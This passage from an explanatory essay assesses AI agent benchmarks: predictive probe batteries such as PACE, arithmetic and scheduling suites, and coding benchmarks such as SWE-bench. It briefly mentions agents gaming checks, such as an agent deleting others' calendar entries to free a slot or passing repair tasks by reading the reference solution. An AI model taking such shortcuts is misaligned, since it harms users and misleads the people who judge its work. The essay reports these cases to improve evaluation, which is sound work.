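| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

Running a random part of the target benchmark would cost roughly a hundred times as much as PACE for the same accuracy, so PACE is useful for checking a model many times during development.

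The small error on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence of accurate prediction. Lasso, a standard regression method that Song and colleagues used for comparison, missed by only 2.8 points there, even though its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.15 with the true scores. The 14 models probably score so close together that almost any forecast in the right range has a small error.

PACE's choice of questions shows how little a predictive battery needs to resemble its target. The table shows how many of the 100 questions came from each of three sources, out of 19 in total.

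| Target | PlanBench (planning) | VisualWebBench (web pages shown as images) | VisualPuzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 37 | 6 | 14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 34 | 29 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 22 | 10 | 6 |
| SWT-Bench | 56 | 34 | 5 |

SWE-bench Verified is a text-only coding benchmark, yet 63 of its 100 questions come from the two visual sources and only seven come from benchmarks that involve writing code. SWE-bench Multimodal, which includes images, has only 16 questions from the visual sources.

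Song and colleagues explain that the simple coding questions don't separate the 14 models because most of them can already handle those questions. An adaptive test avoids routine requests for the same reason. Another possible explanation is that some of the models, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder, take only text. Visual questions would then partly separate text-only models from the others, and would underrate a new text-only model that was excellent at coding.

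Chance may also have played a part in the selections, because PACE chooses from 44,238 questions using results from 13 models. If none of the questions had any predictive value and six models passed each one by luck, those six would still be exactly the six best or the six worst models on the target for about 50 questions. The real questions clearly contain some signal, since the predictions work for models left out of the selection. But Song and colleagues seem to go too far in reading the selections as a profile of the skills each target demands. They do caution that the weights on individual questions may be unreliable with so few models.

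### Does the prediction hold for a new kind of agent?

A visual puzzle can predict coding scores only as long as the same things make a model good at both. General improvements in training tend to raise both scores. But if a developer trains a model heavily on repairing code, its coding score could rise while its puzzle score stays the same, and PACE would underestimate its coding ability. Extra training on images could raise only the puzzle score, and PACE would then overestimate its coding ability.

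Leaving out one model at a time is a mild test of this, because 11 of the 14 models in PACE share a developer with at least one other model in the set. When Song and colleagues left out Claude Opus 4.6, for example, they still calibrated on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. They acknowledge that errors may grow for models with a substantially different architecture or training style.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos provide more encouraging evidence. They predicted the scores of 27 models using only data from before each model's release, plus five of the new model's own scores. The median error was 4.8 points, close to the 4.6 they found when they hid scores at random. However, a new release may be quite similar to its developer's earlier models, which would make its scores easier to predict. SecProbe's test on three held-out models was less open to this problem. Its nine models came from eight developers,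 so at least two of the three came from developers with no model in the calibration set.

Predictions from a few questions are less accurate when the new models are better than the ones used for calibration. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. Every method could use a new model's results on at most 50 questions. When the researchers split the models at random, a simple regression on 50 random questions reduced the error by 37% compared with averaging the 50 results. When they calibrated on weaker models and predicted stronger ones, most methods no longer beat the plain average. Errors tended to be larger for models whose answers differed more from those of the calibration models.

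How well one benchmark predicts another also depends on the developer. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) predicted scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from scores on SWE-bench Verified, holding out one developer's models at a time. The average error ranged from 6.5 points for OpenAI to 12.4 for Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13 points lower on science than predicted from its coding score, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 3 points higher. This evidence is weaker than that from the other studies, because Amin uses a single benchmark as the predictor and relies mostly on developers' self-reported scores, but it does show how much a developer's emphasis can shift the relationship between coding and science scores.

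An agent's performance also depends on its *scaffold*, the software that connects the model to its tools. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) gives the model and the scaffold separate ability values and adds them together. For a new pairing of a known model and a known scaffold, this gave an estimate without running any tasks on the pair, and it was about as accurate as an estimate from ten random tasks. The method doesn't work for a new model, which has no ability value yet. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, studied 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks and found that changing the scaffold made predicted scores less accurate but left rankings fairly stable.

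Stable rankings are enough for someone choosing between agents, but a company that requires 95% reliability needs an accurate score. An error of four points matters little for an agent that scores 60%, but for one with a predicted score of 95%, it could mean 9% failures instead of 5%.

### Tuning to the probes

Developers can also break the correlation on purpose. Song and colleagues warn that anyone who knows the 100 questions could train a model on them and raise its predicted score without making it a better agent. The blogger shash42 argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that this is a general problem, because a benchmark measures the simplest way to improve scores on it.

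Predictive batteries are especially vulnerable to developers training for the test. If a developer trains an agent on the kinds of requests in a representative scheduling battery, the agent may at least get better at scheduling. But training on visual puzzles could raise an agent's predicted coding score without improving its coding. Song and colleagues suggest keeping the questions private or drawing new ones for each evaluation, but neither measure stops a developer from training on puzzles in general.

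### Checking predictions against outcomes

The best argument for predictive batteries is that anyone can check them. A tester can publish a forecast, run the agent on the target and measure the error. Resemblance depends more on judgement. When the scheduling company decided that the number of people and the state of their calendars mattered most, its blueprint gave it no way to find out if it was wrong. Tasks that a person finds similar may also be quite different for an agent.

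This is a real advantage, but PACE checks its forecasts against other benchmarks. To find out whether visual puzzles predict success on its own work, a company would need the results of many agents on a fair sample of that work. The outcomes would then have to be representative instead of the probes. A company with a different mix of tasks also can't reweight a prediction of the overall average. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that a benchmark with a predictable score may still be worth running because it can show where a model fails.

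The two approaches can work together. The one method that reliably beat the plain average in both of Zhang and colleagues' tests, *augmented inverse propensity weighting*, starts with a random sample of the target tasks. It uses other models' results to predict how the new one will do on every task, then corrects the sample average:

estimate = *m* + ((*N* − *n*)/*N*) × (*u* − *t*)

Here *m* is the agent's success rate on the *n* tasks it attempted out of *N*, *t* is its average predicted success on those tasks, and *u* is its average predicted success on the rest. Suppose an agent passes 80% of 50 requests from a log of 1,000, and the predictions average 85% for those 50 and 78% for the other 950. The sample was probably easier than the full log, so the estimate drops to 73%. If the predictions are useless and give every request the same chance of success, the correction is zero and the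 estimate stays at the random sample's 80%. Zhang and colleagues found that the gains were generally modest and shrank as new models outperformed the old ones. The method also needs other agents' results on all 1,000 requests, which are easier to get for a shared benchmark than for a single company's log.

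## How well do arithmetic and scheduling benchmarks serve as probes?

A program can generate arithmetic and scheduling tasks from a few parameters and check the answers exactly, so most checkers are reliable. It can also produce new tasks for every test, which makes memorisation easy to avoid. Whoever chooses the parameters decides the mix of tasks. These two domains therefore show how well benchmarks represent real work when the builder has few other problems to deal with.

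### Drawing numbers at random

Arithmetic tasks differ in at least six ways that affect their difficulty.

| Factor | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Addition | Long division |
| Digit length | 7 × 8 | 7,316 × 8,254 |
| Number of steps | One | Twenty, each using the last result |
| Wording | "12 × 4" | A paragraph about crates and bottles |
| Irrelevant facts | None | Several numbers that the answer doesn't need |
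| Calculator | Available | Not available |

A tester who picks numbers "at random" still has to choose a sampling rule, and the rule determines the mix of digit lengths. Four-digit numbers make up 9,000 of the whole numbers from 1 to 9,999, so a uniform draw gives one 90% of the time. If the program first picks a length, with each equally likely, and then a number of that length, only 25% of the draws have four digits. Suppose an agent has to square numbers without a calculator, with the success rates in the last column.

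| Digits | Share with a uniform draw | Share if length comes first | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | 25% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 25% | 99% |
| 3 | 9% | 25% | 90% |
| 4 | 90% | 25% | 60% |

The agent would score 63% under the first rule and 87% under the second. Both batteries use random numbers from 1 to 9,999 and have perfect checkers.

Neither mix is likely to match anyone's work. An agent that processes invoices mostly multiplies a quantity below 100 by a price in the hundreds or thousands. With two uniform draws, 2% of the probes would have that form, compared with 50% if the program picked each length first. The tester could instead take the lengths from a sample of real invoices.

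Grouping sums by digit length can also hide a smaller stratum. In 2,648 + 3,357, the carry from the units column passes through the tens and the hundreds because the digits in each of those columns add to nine. This happens in about one in 220 random sums, so a battery of 100 random sums has a 64% chance of containing no such case.

### GSM8K and its variants

Most arithmetic at work comes in words. The best-known benchmark of arithmetic word problems is GSM8K, which *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) describes as 8,500 elementary maths problems written by people. The problems vary in story, operations and number of steps, but they are short, in English, and generally include little beyond the facts needed to solve them. Researchers have since made many variants that change one or more of these features.

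GSM1k consists of new problems that people wrote to resemble those in GSM8K, so a lower score on GSM1k than on GSM8K would suggest that a model had memorised the originals. Other variants alter the original problems. The table shows the effects that *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) and *PAPER2LLM++* (2026) cite from studies published in 2023 and 2024.

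| Variant | Change to the problems | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-IC | Irrelevant sentences | Lower accuracy |
| R-GSM | Premises in a different order | Accuracy down by over 30% |
| GSM-Plus | Eight kinds of change | Gap of up to 20% from the original problems |
| GSM-Symbolic | New names and numbers, or extra clauses | Accuracy down by up to 65% after one added clause |

GSM-Symbolic turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates. According to *Reason from Future* (2025), it has 50 versions of the set with new names and quantities, and further versions with one or two extra conditions. A lower score when names or numbers change suggests that the model had memorised the problem or is affected by irrelevant details. If the score falls only when the problem has an extra condition, the model may be worse at longer problems, which are a separate stratum.

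Studies of these variants sometimes blur that distinction. GSM-Plus states that its changes left the inherent difficulty of the questions the same. But one of the changes adds an operation, which makes a problem longer, and most of the 25 models tested lost more than 40% on it.

Counting only the problems that a model gets wrong after a change can also make the change look more harmful than it is. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of problems, in which the second version has different names or number formats, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". It counts a "flip" when the model gets the original right and the variant wrong. A model that gets 95% of each version right, with random errors, would flip on nearly 5% of the pairs even though neither version is harder for it. Counting the pairs in which the model gets only the variant right would show how much of the flip count is noise.

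Generated variants need checking too. GPT-4 wrote the GSM-Plus variants, and human annotators had to revise 18.85% of them. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reduces the checking by rewriting each problem's story but keeping its final answer, so the old answer key still applies.

### Which arithmetic gaps remain

The large drops came from older models, and newer evidence suggests some of the gaps have narrowed. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* applies seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Stronger models mostly handled changes in format and paraphrasing, but GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did much worse as the context grew. This suggests that an invoice agent still needs probes in which the relevant numbers are spread through a long document, though GPT-4o-mini's result is only weak evidence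 about current frontier models.

A calculator no longer gives models much of an advantage on problems at this level. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compares written reasoning with a method called PAL, in which the model writes a Python program and the computer does the arithmetic. PAL originally did very well on GSM-HARD, a variant with larger numbers, but it was the least robust method on GSM-Symbolic. This is probably because the model could already do the arithmetic, so its remaining errors came from misunderstanding the problem and writing the wrong program, which Python doesn't correct.

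A tester whose agent has a calculator should therefore use few probes on long multiplication and more on irrelevant facts, missing information and unusual wording. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) translates GSM-Plus into Bengali, so a tester can also compare results on the same problems in two languages.

A high score on GSM8K is evidence that an agent can solve short, complete word problems in English with numbers of ordinary size, but not that it can do long calculations. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it will solve 96% of four-step problems but only 67% of forty-step ones, assuming that its errors are independent and it never corrects them. GSM-Symbolic adds somewhat longer problems, and passing it makes memorisation a less likely explanation, but all its problems derive from the same 100 GSM8K problems.

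### Finding the only free slot

Scheduling benchmarks mostly test whether a model can produce a schedule that satisfies stated constraints. The task supplies all the facts or the places to find them. Arranging a meeting among colleagues is different because people leave things out, disagree about what suits them and change their plans.

Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2024) generated 3,600 problems of the first kind in plain English for *NATURAL PLAN*. They put flight connections, travel times and calendars in the prompt, so a model needs no tools. They showed five models from that period five worked examples each before the test problems.

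| Task | Number of tasks | Size | Best score | Largest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 1,600 | 3–10 cities | 34.8% | Every model below 5% with ten cities |
| Meeting friends around a city | 1,000 | 1–10 friends | 47.0% | Every model below 10% beyond eight friends |
| Calendar scheduling | 1,000 | 2–7 people, 1–5 days | 48.9% | A smaller decline |

The average score depends heavily on how the program samples problem sizes. Zheng and colleagues draw the number of cities at random from three to ten, so about one trip in eight has ten cities. That share is probably far higher than in any travel agent's bookings, so the average will understate how well a model plans ordinary trips.

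The calendar tasks have a coverage gap that the table doesn't show. One set has two to seven people and a single day, and the other has two people and one to five days. Together they cover only ten of the 30 combinations of people and days. A tester could therefore see good results for large groups and for long periods without ever testing whether an agent can find a time for three people during the week.

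Zheng and colleagues check answers by exact match with a reference plan. This requires a single right answer, so in the calendar tasks they add constraints, such as a request for the earliest available time, until only one slot is right. Real requests often have several acceptable slots or none. An agent that never reports that a meeting is impossible would lose no points, because every calendar task has a solution.

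The newest calendar result comes from *GRASP* (2026), a system that generates, assesses and revises plans. A plain GPT-4o planner scored about 63%, and GRASP improved accuracy by 12.4% at roughly 13.5 times the cost. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so these figures don't show how hard the tasks are for the best models of 2026. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can find the one correct slot when it is given all the calendars.

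### Planning a trip with databases

TravelPlanner comes closer to agent work because the agent has to look up the facts. *PLANET* (2025), a survey of planning benchmarks, describes the benchmark's 1,225 trip requests, which have constraints such as dates and preferences. The agent searches six travel databases and returns a multi-day plan. A script then checks the plan against common sense and the traveller's stated requirements. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPT-4-Turbo converts the free-form plan into a structured one before the script runs, so the check isn't fully mechanical.

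An early GPT-4-Turbo agent passed 0.6% of the tasks. *TriFlow* (2025) reports 91.1% on the 180 validation tasks, using GPT-4o with separate stages for retrieving facts, planning and correcting the plan. Its system passed 96.7% of the easy tasks, 95.0% of the medium ones and 80.0% of the hard ones. GPT-4o was only slightly newer than GPT-4-Turbo, so most of the improvement probably came from the software around the model. A company that uses the same model without that software can't assume it will get similar results.

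TravelPlanner doesn't cover needs that travellers leave unstated or test whether an agent can identify why a trip is impossible. Qi and colleagues built TREK to include both. It has 533 possible trips and 267 that are impossible because of the route, the budget or a request for something that doesn't exist. TREK assigns travellers to types such as "with children" or "elderly travelers" and requires certain facilities for each type. A program checks each plan against the database without using a language model.

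The best of the 15 agents tested, GPT-5.6, met every requirement on only 46.2% of the possible trips, and the median agent did so on 6.6%. GPT-5.6 satisfied the unstated needs in 46.3% of the tasks that had them, but it met each of the other eight requirements at least 86.7% of the time. An agent could therefore do very well on a benchmark that tests only stated requirements and still fail more than half of these trips.

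Some of those failures may arise because the checker's builders decided which facilities each type of traveller requires, and a sensible agent could choose differently. Every task has a reference plan with a perfect score, so the requirements can be met, but an agent may not be able to infer them all from the request.

A benchmark's overall score also depends on how much weight it gives to unsolvable requests. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) scores models on conversations, single requests and unsolvable requests, weighted equally. GPT-5.1 leads GPT-4.1 by 75 to 57 overall, and 15 of those 18 points come from the unsolvable requests, where GPT-5.1 scores 80 and GPT-4.1 scores 35. If only 5% of a travel agency's requests were unsolvable and the rest were split evenly between the other two types, the lead would shrink to about six points.

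### Job shops and projects

A *job shop* is a simplified factory. Each job is a sequence of operations, each operation needs a particular machine for a fixed time, and a machine can do only one thing at once. The goal is to minimise the *makespan*, the time at which the last job finishes. It is easy to check that a schedule is valid, even if nobody knows the best possible one. Researchers therefore measure quality by the gap from the best known makespan:

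gap = 100 × (makespan − best known) / best known

Scheduling benchmarks need to measure both validity and quality because a valid schedule may be terrible. Running the jobs one after another always produces a valid job-shop schedule and requires nothing harder than addition, but it leaves most of the machines idle.

For *SCHEDBench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) turned 1,132 existing scheduling problems into English. The problems include 262 job shops and 700 projects, in which some activities must finish before others start and all share limited resources. In the "multi-mode" projects, the model must also choose how to carry out each activity. Sharma and Sharma tested 13 models without tools and told them to output only the schedule. The table shows how often GPT-5.5, the best of them, produced a valid one.

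| Problem | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job shop | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Single-mode project | 57% (30 activities) | 23% (60) | 4% (90 or 120) | 22% |
| Multi-mode project | 82% (10 activities) | 57% (20) | 31% (30) | 57% |

For projects with 30 activities, GPT-5.5 produced a valid schedule for 57% of the single-mode projects and 31% of the multi-mode ones. Multi-mode projects look easier in the last column only because they are smaller. A user with 30-activity projects who relied on the totals would get the order of difficulty wrong.

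The near-perfect job-shop results show that GPT-5.5 can keep track of a long list of operations, but they don't show that its schedules are good. Across all problem types, its valid schedules had a median gap of 10.5% and a mean gap of 741%, so some were many times longer than necessary.

Wording affected results more than the table shows. The same formal problem can appear with plain labels in a fixed order, or with themed names, paraphrased sentences and shuffled constraints. GPT-5.5 produced valid schedules for 82% of 100 single-mode projects in the plain version and 20% in the varied one. On 100 job shops, it scored 98% in both versions.

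Sharma and Sharma also tested each change separately and found that constraint order had the clearest effect, mainly on weaker models. When only the order varied, GPT-5.5's median change was zero. That doesn't rule out an effect on the projects, because the median would be zero even if reordering affected nearly half the problems. Even the varied wording comes from templates, and real managers would probably describe projects less consistently.

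### When the agent can write a solver

Scheduling software makes a much bigger difference to scheduling problems than a calculator makes to primary-school maths. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code several problems that nobody had solved optimally. The agent could write and run its own programs but had no access to commercial scheduling software.

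The largest problem had 100 jobs, 1,000 machines and 100,000 operations. The longest job takes 522,298 time units, so no schedule can be shorter, and the best known makespan was 533,080. In the best session, the agent first tried to shorten valid schedules and got stuck at 592,865. It then set a target makespan, gave every operation a time window that fitted the target, and moved operations until no two clashed on the same machine. Each time it succeeded, it lowered the target. After 102 minutes and about $10 in model fees, it had a makespan of 527,000. With more computing power, its program reached 525,515, which is 0.62% above the lower bound.

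For comparison, a Llama model in *Starjob* (2025) that was trained to write schedules directly had an average gap of 22% on another suite of job-shop problems. The problems and computing budgets were different, but a tester can't use results from a model without tools to judge an agent that has them.

An unsolved problem is also a very good probe for ruling out memorisation. No schedule as short as 527,000 existed before the experiment, so the agent couldn't have seen one in training. Albrecht and colleagues wrote separate checkers, which rejected every deliberately corrupted schedule they were tested on.

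The paper reports every run, and the results show that the best one alone would have been misleading. On a second problem, where an operation can use any of several machines, the best known makespan was 412. Twelve autonomous sessions produced makespans from 404 to 479, with a median of 418, and only two beat the record. Three sessions stopped on their own after using 4% to 7% of their time.

Albrecht and colleagues chose problems that were easy to check and on which commercial software's solutions were often far from the lower bound. That suits a study of whether agents can improve on existing results, but it means the problems aren't a fair sample of factory scheduling. On one set of problems with transport robots, where processing took much longer than travel, a commercial solver did better than the agent's program.

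A good result on these suites is evidence that an agent can find an efficient schedule when it is given every job, machine and duration. The suites don't include late deliveries, broken machines or unstated constraints. Preferences also get little attention. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) notes that job shops and projects dominate research on scheduling with language models. Its own tests leave out the SCHEDBench problems that score a schedule by weighted penalties for undesirable features.

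### Working in a real calendar

Finding a free slot may be the easy part of an office assistant's scheduling work. *ASPERA* (2025) lists errors that older models made in a simulated calendar. When a user asked for mentoring sessions every two weeks, GPT-4o-mini invented an end date and booked only six months of them. When asked for a room for 20 people on Thursday afternoon, OpenAI's o1 offered rooms that weren't free. A job-shop problem couldn't reveal either error, because it specifies every duration and machine.

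*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tests this kind of work with replicas of four office services, including Google Calendar. The calendar accounts for 60 of the 224 tasks. In one, the agent must create a shared calendar, give a co-organiser permission to edit it, add a party, find a time when a colleague is free to set up telescopes, add the venue and delete a cancelled event. This takes at least seven calls to the calendar service.

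The checker compares the whole database before and after the agent's work. Each task has a list of expected changes, and an agent that makes any other change scores zero for that task. This catches the shortcut described earlier, in which an agent makes room for a meeting by deleting everyone's other appointments.

| Feature of the 60 calendar tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Require changes to existing entries | 93% |
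| Require a deletion | 53% |
| Agent has to look up some of the details it needs | 50 of 60 |
| Low, medium and high ambiguity | 13, 45 and 2 |
| Minimum number of calls | 1 to 24, average 5.9 |

The tasks cover the calendar's functions well, but their mix doesn't reflect how people use the calendar. Pysklo and colleagues sampled the functions with equal probability, much as a tester might choose digit lengths before choosing numbers. Most offices probably move meetings far more often than they create new calendars or change access rights.

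The nine models' calendar scores ranged from 41.4 for Llama 4 Scout to 87.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 3 Flash was narrowly first on file management but seventh on calendars. None of the nine was among the strongest models of autumn 2026, and current agents may do considerably better.

These scores also give partial credit. Across all four services, DeepSeek scored 88.1 but fully completed only 76% of the tasks. The completion rate is more useful to a company, because a meeting booked in the right room on the wrong day is still a failure. However, the main results come from agents that had no documentation for the services. Providing it raised the share of calendar tasks completed by an average of 8.4 percentage points, so companies that supply documentation would probably get somewhat better results.

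Familiarity with the software matters as well. Box, the file-management service in the benchmark, added some functions in July 2025, after the training data for most of the models ended. Without documentation, the models averaged 54.1 on tasks with the new functions and 73.1 on the other Box tasks. The new tasks may have been harder in other ways, but documentation raised scores on them by 19 points, compared with 3.4 on the others. Results from Google Calendar, which is well covered in training data, may therefore not predict how well a model handles a company's own booking system.

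An agent that completes most of the Agent-Diff calendar tasks can probably find the right entries in a familiar calendar and make the requested changes without damaging anything else. Passing every task would still be weak evidence about very ambiguous requests, because only two tasks test them, and passing both gives a 95% lower bound of just 22% on the success rate.

The other people in these tasks appear only as calendar entries. The user gives all the instructions at the start, and nobody declines an invitation or asks to meet earlier. The nine-probe scheduling design has the same gap, since its factors describe a request at one moment. τ²-Bench simulates a customer who replies, but its bookings involve one customer at a time and don't require several people to agree.

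Changes of plan would be fairly easy to add to the test. After the agent's first booking, the test program could enter a refusal from one guest, wait for the agent to respond, and compare the databases as before. Preferences are harder to add. If no time suits everyone, someone has to take the call at ten in the evening, and a checker can judge the agent's choice only if the company has decided what would be fair.

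## How well do coding benchmarks serve as probes?

Public code repositories record problems, their fixes and the tests those fixes had to pass. Benchmark builders can therefore take coding tasks from real work, while builders of arithmetic and scheduling benchmarks mostly have to generate theirs. Tasks taken from real work are more realistic, but they have two problems that freshly generated tasks avoid. Programmers wrote the tests for one fix, so the tests may reject other fixes that work just as well. The fixes are also public, so a model may have seen them in training.

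### From one function to a repository

HumanEval, from 2021, consists of 164 handwritten problems. Each problem requires the agent to write a single function, which the checker runs on test inputs. The agent doesn't have to read existing code or avoid breaking it. A high score shows that an agent can write a short function from a complete description, which is a small part of a programmer's job.

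SWE-bench moved to repairs in existing projects in 2023. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories, according to *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a successor. Each task gives the agent an *issue*, which is a written bug report or feature request, and the code as it stood before the fix. The agent has to change the code to resolve the issue.

The checker then runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after the repair. The second passes on the old code and should still pass, which catches a repair that breaks something else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

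This way of collecting tasks underrepresents several kinds of work. An issue can become a task only if somebody resolved it and wrote tests for the result, so the benchmark has no issues that people argued over and dropped. It also can't include changes that tests don't detect, such as clearer documentation. The tests depend on design decisions that somebody has already made, and the agent never has to review another person's change. Because each task ends with one patch, the checker can't measure whether that patch will make later changes harder, which matters a great deal in maintenance.

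Many of the original tasks were also unfair, with vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this subset as a more reliable measure of how well models solve real software issues. Removing tasks with vague descriptions makes the marking fairer, but it also removes much of a programmer's work of finding out what somebody wants. The remaining tasks are often small. Deng and colleagues count 161 of the 500, or 32%, that need only one or two lines changed.

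### Broken tests and remembered fixes

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first comes from an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

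| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the issue doesn't mention | 49 | Tests import a function by a name that appears only in the original fix |
| Tests check for behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for | 26 | The original change fixed three issues, but the task describes one |
| Other faults | 7 | |

OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 struggled with them, so 59% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of the full 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark, puts the error rate at only 5% to 10%, partly because maintainers, the people in charge of each repository, had merged the original fixes. That is good evidence that the original fixes work, but it doesn't show that the tests accept other correct fixes, and most of the faults OpenAI found were in tests that reject them.

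If OpenAI's count is right, an agent that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score 84%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so the benchmark may have been nearly saturated.

OpenAI's second reason is that models were exposed to the tasks in training. For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the original fix and the tests, and had it spend 15 turns trying to get details of the task from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced the fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID.

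This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much their scores rose as a result. The best clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 tasks account for six points of the score. The effect of exposure could be smaller than that, because some of the solutions may have been good guesses, or larger, because exposure may also have helped on sound tasks.

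Both problems distort the results within a stratum without changing the mix of tasks, so neither is a coverage fault. Broken tests lower the score and exposure raises it, but the two effects don't simply cancel out. When a test requires a name that the task doesn't mention, an agent that remembers the name can pass, while an equally good programmer that doesn't remember it fails. PACE's visual puzzles predict scores on this benchmark, so they would predict those errors too.

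### Larger changes and private code

Deng and colleagues designed SWE-bench Pro to deal with exposure and with the small size of the tasks. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Open |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private code bought from start-ups |

The public and held-out repositories in SWE-Bench Pro have licences that discourage companies from using the code in commercial training data. The builders left out changes of a few lines, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files. They also capped the number of tasks from each repository so that no single project dominates. The public set covers Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. These choices fill some of the gaps in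 SWE-bench Verified, but a team that spends half its time on one-line fixes will find no probes for that work in Pro.

Two models appear in the results that Deng and colleagues published for both the public and the commercial set.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 41.8% | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 9.1% |

Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of company code. The models' familiarity with the public repositories could also explain part of it, since a licence may discourage training on code but doesn't prevent it. For a company that wants an agent to work on its private code, the cause matters less than the size of the drop. Both models date from 2025, and the best score on the public set has since risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but that rise doesn't show how much performance on private code has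 improved.

To avoid the unfair tests of earlier versions, people rewrote each task description in SWE-bench Pro, added a list of requirements taken from the tests and, where needed, named the functions that the tests expect. These changes didn't prevent most of the problems. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro after giving up on Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the public set. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. In separate reviews of these tasks, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken, and engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all 731 tasks are broken.

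The faults fall into four types: tests that demand unstated details, descriptions that omit requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that check too little and so let incomplete work pass. The engineers considered this last type the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the other review.

The other three types mostly cause good solutions to fail. By the engineers' count, they affect about 25% of tasks, so an agent with no inside knowledge might score only about 75%. The best models scored above 80%, perhaps because they inferred unstated requirements from nearby code or remembered the original fix, or because the engineers judged some tasks too harshly. The score alone can't separate these explanations. A pass on SWE-bench Pro, or on any benchmark of repository repair, is also poor evidence of skill if the agent could read the reference solution. *Do Agent Benchmarks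 Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of shortcut.

Even with better tests, the benchmark would leave out unclear requests. Deng and colleagues say they tested models "without any ambiguity" and acknowledge that real software tasks can be underspecified. A perfect score on a fully repaired version would therefore be weak evidence of how a model would handle a request such as "the export is broken again, can you sort it out?"

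### Requests that leave things out

The 80 coding tasks in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) are short messages from an imaginary developer, algorithm engineer, product manager, tester or operations worker. The messages often deliberately leave out which file to change, what to do in unusual cases and how far the change should go. The agent has to work these out from the project and make the change. Hidden tests then check the result.

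The builders took 34 of the tasks from real changes to open-source projects. Another 24 ask the agent to rebuild existing software from scratch, including four that move code from other languages into Python, and the remaining 22 use invented projects. The builders chose this mix by comparing it with internal categories of what users ask for. No other coding suite discussed here tried to match a record of use, but this record describes Tencent's users and outsiders can't inspect it.

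OpenAI counted missing requirements as a fault, while the Tencent team treats them as part of the work. The two positions are compatible if the agent can recover the missing information from the project. OpenAI's reviewers used much the same rule, excusing omissions that a programmer could resolve by reading nearby code. But someone has to decide for each task what a competent programmer would infer. The Tencent team validates each task by running the tests on a reference solution and on the untouched project, but neither run shows whether the tests would accept a solution based on another sensible reading of the request.

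The agent also can't reply to the person who sent the message. A good programmer who received a vague request to delete customer records would ask which ones. The agent in this benchmark has to guess, and it is tested on how well it does so. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the agent knows when to ask.

With 80 tasks across five roles, each role has an average of 16 tasks. If an agent passed 16 out of 16, the lower bound on its success rate for that role would be 83%. The team has also published the tests and solutions with the tasks, so future models may train on them. It plans to replace tasks over time, and older scores will then be comparable only with scores from the same version.

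### Would a maintainer accept the change?

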